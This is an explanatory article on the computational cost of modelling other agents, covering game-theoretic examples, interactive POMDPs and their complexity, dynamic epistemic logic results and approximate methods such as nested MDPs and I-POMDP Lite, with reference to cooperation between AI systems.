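# The computational cost of modelling other agents and its effect on cooperation between AI systems

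## What it means for one agent to model another, and how the cost is measured

To model another agent is to build a representation of its beliefs, goals or program in order to predict what it will do. Negotiators and poker players do this, and software agents need to do it when they trade with each other or share a task. The other agent is usually making predictions too, so each agent's prediction depends on the other's. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, describes what such agents might settle on. How much computation they need to get there is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires.

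Suppose that Ann and Ben can each join a shared project or stay out. If both join, each gets 3. If both stay out, each gets 1. If only one joins, that one gets 0 and the other gets 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the payoffs come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems. If Ann thinks Ben will join with probability *p*, joining is worth 3*p* to her and staying out is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should join when *p* is above one half. Both of them want the outcome in which both join, and would stay out only if they doubted the other would join. But Ben is reasoning about Ann in the same way, so to find *p* she has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to join, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

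Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the term from Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work. A nested belief is a belief about a belief, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks. Modelling depth is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that an agent uses.

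Game theorists call everything private to Ben that affects his choices his type, and this is what Ann would have to know to predict him. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), a type includes an agent's beliefs, its preferences, the actions open to it and its picture of how the world works. In a Bayesian game, players are unsure of each other's types and assign probabilities to them. Since Ben's type includes his beliefs about Ann's type, which includes her beliefs about his, a complete description of either type may never end.

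### The prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt a good prediction is enough to bring about cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is less kind. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. Here defecting is Ann's best response to either of Ben's moves, since it gets her 4 instead of 3 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same holds for Ben. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly involving chance, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia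 of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess.

Prediction matters only when a player's move can depend on it. Ann defects whatever she predicts Ben will do, so predicting him does not help her. But if Ben cooperates exactly when he foresees that Ann will cooperate, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate. Ben now has to predict Ann, however, and if she has adopted the same rule, each waits for the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same problem in software, where two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

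### A single planner, and where the second one goes

The standard description of one agent planning in a world it sees only in part is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the observations the agent may receive, their probabilities, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and after taking action *a* and observing *o* it revises that belief by Bayes' rule:

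$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

In words, the agent's new belief in state *s′* is proportional to how likely the observation is in *s′*, times the probability that the agent reached *s′*, given its previous belief.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with the tiger game. One of two doors hides a prize and the other a tiger. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises its confidence to about 97 per cent and the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7.

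If a second agent in the room also opens doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever it does, a POMDP can represent that agent only as noise in the transition probabilities. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, where each door opens with probability 0.1 per turn, the same two growls leave the first agent only about 95 per cent sure, because the tiger may have moved between them. Because the noise is fixed, the first agent also cannot learn over repeated turns that the second is cautious, or that it too is waiting for a second growl. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi address this with the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which the hidden state includes models of the other agent.

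### Where the counting starts

Most practical schemes keep the regress finite by starting with an agent that does not reason about others and counting upwards from it. They differ in which agent they number zero.

Level-*k* models come from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a level-0 player as one who follows a fixed rule, usually choosing at random, and a level-*k* player as one who best-responds to players of level *k* − 1. In its example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. As *k* increases, these choices approach 0, the number everyone picks at the Nash equilibrium.

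A level-0 agent in an I-POMDP is already a full planner. It solves an ordinary POMDP that treats the other agent as noise, so it is roughly a level-1 player in the level-*k* sense. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) count depth of mentalising from −1, which is an agent that only reacts. Their depth-0 agent infers its partner's preferences from the partner's moves but assumes that the partner only reacts, while their depth-1 agent allows for a partner who is also learning about the agent. Research on language-model agents has its own labels. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a "ToM-0" agent chooses the best action while treating its partner as part of the environment.

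| What the agent does | Level-*k* | I-POMDP level | Depth of mentalising | ToM-*k* agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a simple rule without modelling anyone | 0 | none ("subintentional") | −1 | none |
| Plans against a partner it takes to be unreasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans against a partner like the one in the row above | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plans against a partner one step deeper again | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

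For most purposes, adding one to an I-POMDP level or a depth of mentalising gives the level-*k* number. The match is rough because a level-0 I-POMDP agent learns nothing about its partner, while Alon and colleagues' depth-0 agent learns something.

Tests of theory of mind give each question an order, which is the number of nested beliefs it asks about. In the Hi-ToM test, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes it, "Where is the object?" has order 0, "Where does Ann think the object is?" has order 1, and "Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is?" has order 2. This count excludes whoever answers the question. *EnactToM* (2026), a test in which agents must act on what they know about each other's beliefs, includes the acting agent in its nesting depth, so its tasks of depth 2 have order 1. Correct answers to the higher-order Hi-ToM questions show that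 a system can follow a chain of beliefs when asked about it, but not that it uses one when it chooses a move, which *EnactToM* is designed to test.

### Measuring the cost

Complexity theorists measure computational cost by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A host who wants every pair of 20 guests to shake hands has 190 handshakes to arrange, while a host who wants to consider every possible group of them for the top table has about a million groups to go through. With 40 guests, there are 780 handshakes and about a trillion groups. Theorists call an algorithm fast if its work grows polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of handshakes grows this way, but the number of groups grows exponentially, doubling with each added guest.

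The classes that matter for modelling other agents are these:

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is one of them.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as whether a host can spread the guests over three tables with no two enemies together. Checking a seating plan is easy, but finding one may not be.
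- PPAD contains search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be far away. Picture a building in which no room has more than two doors: someone who starts in a room with one door and keeps walking must end in another such room, perhaps after exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is as hard as anything in this class.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps is among the hardest of them.
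- NEXP resembles NP, except that the solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Planning for a team whose members see different things reaches this level.
- An undecidable problem is one that no program answers correctly for every input, however long it runs. POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps are undecidable in general.

A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Theorists have proved that no fast method exists for NEXP-complete problems. They believe, but have not proved, the same of problems complete for NP, PPAD or PSPACE. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported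 rumors of unpublished AI results the same day.

Garrido-Merchán shows how quickly even a tiny POMDP grows. With two actions and two observations, there are 64 possible histories after three steps and 1,048,576 after ten. A complete plan names an action for every possible history, so there are about two million plans for three steps, and the number of plans for ten steps has more than 105,000 digits.

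He also warns against reading too much into the word "polynomial". These results give computing time relative to the size of the game written out in full, which can itself be enormous. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625, so a method that is fast relative to the size of the table may still be far too slow when there are many agents. The results also assume that the planner knows the rules of the game. An agent that has to learn them also needs trials, and a bound on computing time does not give the number of trials.

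### What a hardness proof leaves open

Worst-case hardness means that no fast method solves every instance of a problem, though many instances may still be easy. For most of the classes above, this assumes that theorists' beliefs about them are right. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is an instance of the PPAD-complete problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, but it can be solved with four comparisons between payoffs. The games that agents meet in practice often have structure that makes them similarly easy, although this has to be checked. A worst-case proof also does not show that instances drawn at random are hard, which cryptography requires. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the benefits people once expected from a proof that P equals NP. This is a specialist's informal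 judgement, but it fits the experience that problems with very hard worst cases can often be solved in practice.

An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. The Shapley value, a way of dividing credit within a group, is the average of what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. For 20 members there are more than two billion billion orders, and for weighted voting, computing the value exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Programmers therefore estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. But even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof that in some two-player games played over many turns, finding even a roughly correct equilibrium is PPAD-hard if each player's strategy may depend only on the current state. When exact prediction is shown to be hard, it is therefore worth checking whether an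 approximation is easier, but each approximation has to be analysed separately.

### Why researchers on cooperative AI care

Giving each AI system good goals does not remove the need to model other agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the whole service. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower number, split evenly if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that expects its partner to choose 7 can get 10 by choosing 6. A partner that foresees this chooses 5, and the same reasoning continues down to the only equilibrium, where both choose 0 and each gets 2. The service is then worthless, even though both agents care mostly about its quality. In this example, more layers of mutual prediction lead to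 a worse outcome, so the cost of modelling is not always an obstacle to cooperation.

Software differs from people in ways that directly affect prediction, and this might change the outcome. Clifton writes that advanced AI may change agents' ability to model each other and to make credible commitments, which bind an agent in a way that others can see or verify. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that copying is normal for software, so an AI agent may well face a near-copy of itself, and that agents may be able to read each other's code before acting. Researchers have built formal games on both ideas, including simulation games, in which a player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do, and program equilibrium, in which the players submit programs that read each other's code.

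In some settings an agent needs little computation to predict a copy of itself, and an agent's code is better evidence of what it will do than a promise. But two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish, so neither gets a prediction even though both have complete access to the code. It is still an open question how much computation agents need to predict one another well enough to cooperate, and how far approximation can reduce that amount. It is also unclear what happens to trust, commitment and the detection of lies when one side can use more computation than the other.

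## Planning while modelling another planner: interactive POMDPs

An I-POMDP planner carries out every step of predicting another agent, so it shows how much computation prediction takes. In an I-POMDP, Ann keeps a belief about the state of the world and about Ben, including what Ben believes. She works out what he is likely to do and picks her best reply. She does not look for a Nash equilibrium, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons for this. A game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium strategy gives Ann no guidance if Ben fails to play his part in it. Ann instead has to keep a model of Ben and revise it after every turn.

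### The parts of the framework

With Ann as agent *i* and Ben as agent *j*, Ann's I-POMDP has six parts:

$$(IS_i,\; A,\; T_i,\; R_i,\; \Omega_i,\; O_i), \qquad \text{with } IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Here *S* is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of models of Ben that Ann considers possible. Each interactive state in $IS_i$ combines a physical state with a model of Ben, for example "the tiger is on the left, and Ben is 85 per cent sure that it is". *A* is the set of joint actions, each consisting of one action from each agent. $T_i$ gives the probability that a joint action takes the world from one physical state to another. $R_i$ is Ann's payoff, which could depend on what Ben believes but usually depends only on the physical state and the actions. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations Ann may receive, and $O_i$ gives their probabilities.

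Some models of Ben are simple rules with no goals, such as choosing every action with equal probability. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these subintentional. An intentional model, also called a type, consists of Ben's belief and a "frame", which holds everything else about him, such as his payoffs, the accuracy of his hearing and how far ahead he plans. Ann assumes that Ben chooses the best action for his type, or picks at random if several are equally good. So to predict his action with an intentional model, she has to solve his planning problem.

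This assumption of optimal play is strong when planning takes a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may also depend on its processor speed and memory. Ann could add these to Ben's type and predict him better, but this would make her own problem even more complex. The basic framework leaves them out, so if Ben cuts his planning short, he may do something that none of Ann's intentional models predicts.

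Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make two further assumptions, which they regard as part of agents' autonomy. "Model non-manipulability" means Ann's actions do not directly change Ben's beliefs or goals. She can change his beliefs only by changing something he can observe, for instance by opening a door so that he hears it creak. "Model non-observability" means she cannot see his beliefs or goals and has to infer them from the effects of his actions. Agents that can read each other's code violate the second assumption, so the framework does not cover them as it stands.

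### How Ann revises her beliefs

In an ordinary POMDP, Ann predicts how her action will change the world and then corrects the prediction in light of what she observes. With Ben in the room she has more to do:

1. For each model of Ben that she considers possible, she solves his planning problem to find out what he would have done.
2. She combines his action with her own to predict the new physical state.
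3. For every observation Ben might then have received, she works out what he would now believe, and how likely that observation was.
4. She weights each resulting combination of physical state and model by how well it fits her own observation, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Written as a formula, with $\theta_j$ for Ben's type and $b_j$ for the belief inside it, the update is:

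$$b_i'(s', \theta_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, \theta_j} b_i(s, \theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\; T_i(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\; O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\; \tau(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j')$$

The term $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ is the probability that a Ben of this type takes action $a_j$. Ann must solve Ben's problem to know this probability. The last term, $\tau$, equals 1 if Ben would move from belief $b_j$ to belief $b_j'$ after doing $a_j$ and observing $o_j$, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs only over earlier types with the same frame as the new one, because Ben's frame, unlike his beliefs, stays the same during the game.

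The formula sums over all of Ben's possible observations because Ann never finds out what he observed. If Ben is modelling Ann, computing $\tau$ means running the same formula with the roles reversed, which requires updating Ben's model of Ann, and so on down through the nested models.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) explains why Ann can't easily treat Ben's belief as one more hidden variable and use a standard POMDP solver. A POMDP solver starts from a table of transition probabilities, which here would have to describe how Ben's belief changes. That change depends on what he does, so Ann would have to solve his planning problem before she could fill in the table.

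### One growl in the two-agent tiger game

The two-agent tiger game keeps the payoffs and the 85 per cent accurate growls of the one-agent version. The tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. An agent that listens also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, and this signal correctly indicates the other agent's action 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose that neither agent has any idea where the tiger is, and that Ann knows this about Ben. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

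Ann begins by solving Ben's problem. If he thinks each side equally likely, opening a door has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, while listening costs him only 1. So he listened too, and the tiger has not moved. Ben must have heard a growl, but Ann does not know from which side. If he heard it from the left, he now gives the left side a probability of 0.85. If he heard it from the right, he gives it 0.15. When the tiger really is on the left, he hears it there 85 per cent of the time, so the probability that the tiger is on the left and Ben has heard it there is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Ann finds the other three combinations in the same way:

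| Where the tiger is | Ben's probability for "left" | Ann's probability before using her own growl | Ann's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

To get the last column, Ann multiplies the two "left" rows by 0.85 and the two "right" rows by 0.15, her chances of hearing a growl from the left in each case. She then divides each result by their total, 0.5. The silence makes no difference, because she was already certain that Ben had listened.

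Ann is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, exactly as she would be if she were alone. She has also gained an estimate of what Ben believes. Adding the two rows in which he favours the left gives 0.745, so she thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that he agrees with her.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also work through a harder case, in which Ann starts with no information about what Ben believes. After she has listened once and heard the same growl and silence, with two turns left, she predicts that he will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left door with probability 0.009. A POMDP that treats Ben as fixed noise keeps these probabilities at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, whatever has happened in the game.

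Better predictions raise Ann's payoff only if the game lasts long enough for her to use them. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's calculations, the I-POMDP and the noise model do equally well when one turn remains. With two turns, the I-POMDP does better because Ann allows for Ben playing his last turn differently from the one before. Following his changing beliefs helps her only when three or more turns remain. Suppose she is fairly sure where the tiger is and then hears a creak. The tiger has probably moved, and Ben, who now knows nothing about its position, will probably not open a door for the next two turns. Two matching growls are then enough for her to open a door, even the one she first thought dangerous.

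### How the possibilities multiply

One turn of listening took Ann from two interactive states to four, and a second takes her to eight. Ben treats Ann as noise, so two growls from the left raise his belief that the tiger is on the left only to the 0.95 found earlier, and two from the right lower it to about 0.05. He also gives more weight to the recent growl, so his belief is about 0.38 after a left growl followed by a right one, and about 0.62 after the reverse order. Ann has to keep track of all four of these possible beliefs, each combined with both positions of the tiger. After ten turns of listening, Ben might have heard any of 1,024 sequences of growls.

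That count ignores the creaks. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, study a graphical version of the I-POMDP and count all six of Ben's possible observations (two growls times three door sounds), so that one model of him can become six after a single turn. Ten turns then give about 60 million sequences. If several of Ben's actions are equally good, Ann needs a separate branch for each of those as well. In general, $|M|$ models at one step can become as many as

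$$|M| \times |A_j| \times |\Omega_j|$$

at the next, where $|A_j|$ is the number of Ben's actions and $|\Omega_j|$ the number of his observations. With three actions and six observations, ten models can become 180 after one turn and 3,240 after two.

Planning researchers call this growth in the number of possible histories the curse of history. It affects even a single agent, because its plan has to cover everything it might observe. Zeng and Doshi point out that Ann faces Ben's curse of history as well as her own. But the bound is a worst case. Many of the models will lead to the same behaviour, and Ann can merge those without changing her best plan.

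### Building the levels

So far Ben has treated Ann as noise, which makes him a level-0 agent and Ann a level-1 agent. A level-2 Ann has beliefs about the tiger and about a level-1 Ben, who has beliefs about the tiger and about a level-0 Ann. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz write the interactive states of a level-*l* agent as

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times \Theta_{j,\,l-1}$$

where $\Theta_{j,\,l-1}$ is the set of Ben's types at level *l* − 1. The original definition also lets Ann consider shallower models and subintentional ones.

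Because the nesting stops at level 0, Ann can solve the problem from the bottom up. A level-0 model is an ordinary POMDP. Once she has solved it, she knows how that agent will act, so she can treat the level-1 problem as a POMDP too. She repeats this for each level up to her own.

Now suppose that each agent considers *M* models of the other at every level. To solve her own problem at level *l*, Ann has to solve *M* models at level *l* − 1. Each of these requires *M* models at level *l* − 2, which makes $M^2$ there, and by level 0 the number has reached $M^l$. The total is

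$$1 + M + M^2 + \dots + M^l = O(M^l)$$

where the *O* means that the total grows in proportion to $M^l$, the largest term. With 10 models at each level and a depth of 3, Ann has to solve 1,111 POMDPs, of which 1,000 are at the bottom. At a depth of 5 the total is 111,111. This assumes that every model comes with its own list of ten. If the lists overlap, Ann can solve a shared model once and reuse the result, so the real number may be much smaller.

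Fixing *M* also hides a problem that begins at level 2. Ben's level-0 belief about the tiger is a single number between 0 and 1. If Ann is unsure what that number is, her level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger, showing how likely she thinks each number is. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves, which can have any shape and may need any number of parameters to describe. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz argue that a computable belief at level 2 or above therefore cannot assign a probability to every possible lower-level belief. In practice, designers have to restrict the agent to beliefs that a limited number of parameters can describe.

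If the nesting never stops, there is no level 0 to start from. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that belief updates and optimal actions are then only "asymptotically computable". A program can produce better and better approximations but never reaches the exact answer.

### What the hardness results show

Solving a finitely nested I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of turns and undecidable when the number of turns is unlimited. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive both results from the count above, since solving an I-POMDP amounts to solving many POMDPs.

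But the single-agent POMDP already has both properties. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved the first in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. PSPACE-hardness therefore doesn't measure the computation added by modelling another agent.

The complexity class stays the same because PSPACE limits memory rather than time. A computer can solve 1,111 POMDPs one after another, reusing the same memory, but this takes 1,111 times as long as solving one. The class changes when a planner has to design the behaviour of a whole team. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, describe the proof that this problem is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. An I-POMDP agent's task is easier in one respect, because it only computes a reply to a given set of models and does not search for the best combination of plans.

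Undecidability is also a limited obstacle, because it concerns exact questions, such as whether any plan is worth more than a given amount. Ann can find approximate answers with value iteration, a standard method that starts from a rough estimate of what each belief is worth and improves it by looking one turn further ahead in each round. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this converges for finitely nested I-POMDPs, as it does for POMDPs, if Ann discounts future payoffs. If she values each turn's payoff at 90 per cent of the one before, and no payoff is larger than 100 in size, 66 rounds bring the error below 1. But the rounds themselves are difficult to compute, because a plan for 66 turns with six possible observations per turn may have to cover more than $10^{51}$ sequences of observations.

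Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz measured how much nesting slows planning by timing a single belief update in the tiger game, using a method that represents the possible beliefs by a grid of 500 points. The update took about 22 seconds at level 1 and almost 35 minutes at level 2. These times are from a Pentium IV and would be shorter on current hardware, but the extra level made the update about 96 times slower. In a larger problem, in which a drone searches nine sectors for a target that may move to avoid it, they could not run the grid method at level 2. Sampling methods are much faster, but the computation in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's version still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

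According to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of turns planned ahead and the complexity of the state space. A designer who wants to add a level of nesting may therefore have to shorten the planning horizon or simplify the model of the world.

Some current work avoids the problem by dropping the planning. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a level-2 agent that learns which of 24 possible card-sorting rules a human teacher has in mind. The agent tracks what the teacher seems to think it has learned and speaks up when this differs from what it has actually learned, for example by pointing out that it has not yet ruled out another rule. In a study with 30 participants, people chose more informative cards with this agent than with one that tracked only the rule. But the agent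 only updates its nested beliefs, and Callaghan and colleagues write that they "do not solve the I-POMDP and thereby avoid its costliest aspect". This works because the agent only has to choose a helpful remark. An agent deciding whether to trust a partner with something valuable would usually have to consider how the partner might respond several steps later, which requires the planning that was left out here.

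### What a level-*l* agent cannot represent

A level-*l* Ann considers only models of Ben up to level *l* − 1, however much computing power she has. If Ben reasons at level *l* or deeper, none of her intentional models describes him. She cannot discover this by updating her beliefs, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the models she started with. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that such an agent is only "boundedly optimal" and may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

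The limit applies even when both agents reason to the same depth. Suppose Ann and Ben are both level-1 agents, and Ben has heard a growl from the left and then one from the right. Ann assumes that he treats her as noise, so she expects him to give the left side a probability of 0.38. But Ben has worked out that she was listening both times and that the tiger has not moved, so the two growls cancel out and his probability is 0.5. The error is harmless here because he will listen again either way. It could hurt Ann in a game where a small difference in belief changes what he does, and a deeper Ben could exploit it. Ann can correct this mistake by moving up to level 2, but if Ben does the same, he is again outside her set of models. Removing the limit on depth does not solve the problem, because an agent that models every possible modeller has to include models of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi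 note that this leads to an impossibility result much like the halting problem.

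## Where the cost comes from, and how approximate methods reduce it

An I-POMDP agent has to handle nested beliefs, another agent's choices, observations it cannot see and a history that grows every turn, so you can't tell from the total computation which of these makes the problem hard. One way to separate them is to study an easier task. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) studied one in which an observer watches a series of events and then has to work out who believes what, but nobody has to choose an action. Cognitive scientists had often claimed that theory of mind is computationally intractable, although people use it every day, and van de Pol and colleagues wanted to make that claim precise.

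### Tracking beliefs without planning

Dynamic epistemic logic is a formal language for describing how events change what agents know and believe. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, each with its own facts, and arrows from each world to the worlds an agent considers possible there. In a given world, an agent believes something if it is true in every world that the agent's arrows lead to from there. An update lists the events that may just have happened. Each event can have a precondition, which must hold for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which is the change it makes to the facts. Arrows between events show which events each agent thinks may have happened.

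Suppose that Ann leaves her key in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves it to a cupboard while she is away. At first there is one world, with the key in the drawer. The update contains two events, "Ben moves the key" and "nothing happens". Ben knows which one occurred, while Ann assumes that nothing happened. The observer pairs each old world with each event that could occur in it, and draws an agent's arrow between two pairs if that agent had an arrow between the worlds and also between the events. The result is two worlds:

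| World | Where the key is | What Ben considers possible there | What Ann considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual): Ben moved the key | Cupboard | World 1 | World 2 |
| 2: nothing happened | Drawer | World 2 | World 2 |

To find out where Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is, the observer starts in world 1, follows Ben's arrow back to world 1 and then follows Ann's arrow to world 2, where the key is in the drawer. For each additional layer of belief, the observer only has to follow another set of arrows.

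Building the worlds takes the most computation. If every update has $e$ possible events, a single starting world may become $e^u$ worlds after $u$ updates. With four events and twenty updates, that is about a trillion worlds.

### Which ingredient makes the task hard

Van de Pol and colleagues prove that deciding whether a belief statement is true after a series of updates is PSPACE-complete. They do this by translating logical puzzles of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that..." into statements about beliefs, replacing "for every" with "this agent believes" and "there is" with "this agent considers it possible". Longer puzzles therefore need more deeply nested belief statements, which might suggest that depth causes the difficulty.

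But the task is already NP-hard for statements with only one layer of belief. Imagine that Ann waits outside while 20 guests sit down at three tables. Each guest's choice of table is an update with three possible events, and Ann cannot tell which occurred. By the end there are $3^{20}$ worlds, or about 3.5 billion. "Ann considers it possible that no two enemies share a table" has only one layer of belief, but a fast method for checking such statements would also solve the host's problem of seating enemies apart, which is as hard as any problem in NP. The proofs for shallow statements use the same idea, with logical formulas instead of guests.

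Van de Pol and colleagues then asked which quantities must stay small to make the task manageable. They call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if computation time grows explosively only with those quantities and at a manageable rate with everything else. In the table below, "conditions" are the preconditions of events, and "statement" is the belief statement being checked.

| Kept small | Free to grow | Tractable? |
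|---|---|---|
| Events per update, number of updates | Agents, facts, depth, length of conditions and statement | Yes |
| Agents, events per update, depth, length of conditions and statement | Facts, number of updates | Not unless P = NP |
| Facts, events per update, depth, length of conditions and statement | Agents, number of updates | Not unless P = NP |
| Agents, facts, events per update, depth, length of statement | Length of conditions, number of updates | Not unless P = NP |
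| Agents, number of updates, depth, length of conditions and statement | Facts, events per update | Believed not |
| Agents, facts, number of updates, depth, length of statement | Length of conditions, events per update | Believed not |
| Facts, number of updates, depth, length of conditions | Agents, events per update, length of statement | Believed not |

Nesting depth is small in every intractable case and can grow freely in the tractable one, so van de Pol and colleagues conclude that their results do not identify it as a source of complexity. They add that people may still struggle with deep nesting for other reasons, such as limited working memory. It is also unclear whether real situations stay within the tractable case. Formal versions of psychologists' false-belief tests have needed at most four events per update, but those tests are deliberately simple.

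In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, de Haan and van de Pol (2018) show that model checking is PSPACE-hard even with only two agents and three basic facts. Their proof needs only one kind of update, the semi-private announcement. For example, Ayla flips a coin and looks at it while Blair watches, so Blair learns that Ayla knows the result without learning the result. If every update is a public announcement, model checking takes only polynomial time, because each announcement is a single event and so can eliminate possible worlds but not multiply them.

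In this setting, the computational cost comes from private observations that accumulate over a long history. Depth of nesting may still contribute to the cost in an I-POMDP, where each extra layer also adds another planning problem.

### Planning when both agents see everything

*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) keeps the planning but removes the private observations. In its nested MDP, both agents always see the state of the world. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP without the hidden state.) A level-0 Ann assumes Ben acts at random. A level-*k* Ann assumes he reasons at one of the levels below *k*, and gives each of those levels a probability.

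To plan at level 3, Ann needs Ben's plans for levels 0, 1 and 2. His plans depend in turn on hers for levels 0 and 1. Including her own level-3 plan, she has six planning problems to solve, and at level 5 she would have ten. An I-POMDP agent of that depth with ten models per level may have to solve more than 100,000. The total work for a nested MDP is

$$O(k\,h\,|S|^2)$$

where *h* is the number of turns planned ahead and $|S|$ the number of states, with the numbers of actions held fixed. Doubling the depth only doubles the work.

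Ann can save this computation because Ben's plan at each level is a table with an entry for every combination of state and number of turns left. The table doesn't depend on what he has seen in the past, so she can compute it once and reuse it. In an I-POMDP, she needs a separate prediction for every belief he might privately hold, and each of those beliefs may involve several beliefs about her. Adding levels multiplies the computation only when there are several models at each level.

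Hoang and Low propose a shortcut, I-POMDP Lite, for a world that Ann sees only in part. Ann tracks her own uncertainty about the state but assumes that Ben sees it perfectly and follows a nested MDP plan. She can then look up his action for each state without tracking his beliefs.

I-POMDP Lite was compared with an I-POMDP solver, then reported to be the best available, in a competitive game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 observations. The I-POMDP solver took about three minutes to plan two turns ahead. At three turns it ran out of memory, because the number of combinations of states and beliefs had grown from about 66,000 to 1.6 million. I-POMDP Lite planned ten turns ahead in 24 seconds. It also scored higher against an opponent that saw only part of the state (17.4 against 13.3), although the I-POMDP solver's assumptions fitted that opponent exactly. Planning further ahead apparently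 made up for the less accurate model. Against an opponent that saw everything, I-POMDP Lite scored 24.7 and the I-POMDP solver lost 37.9.

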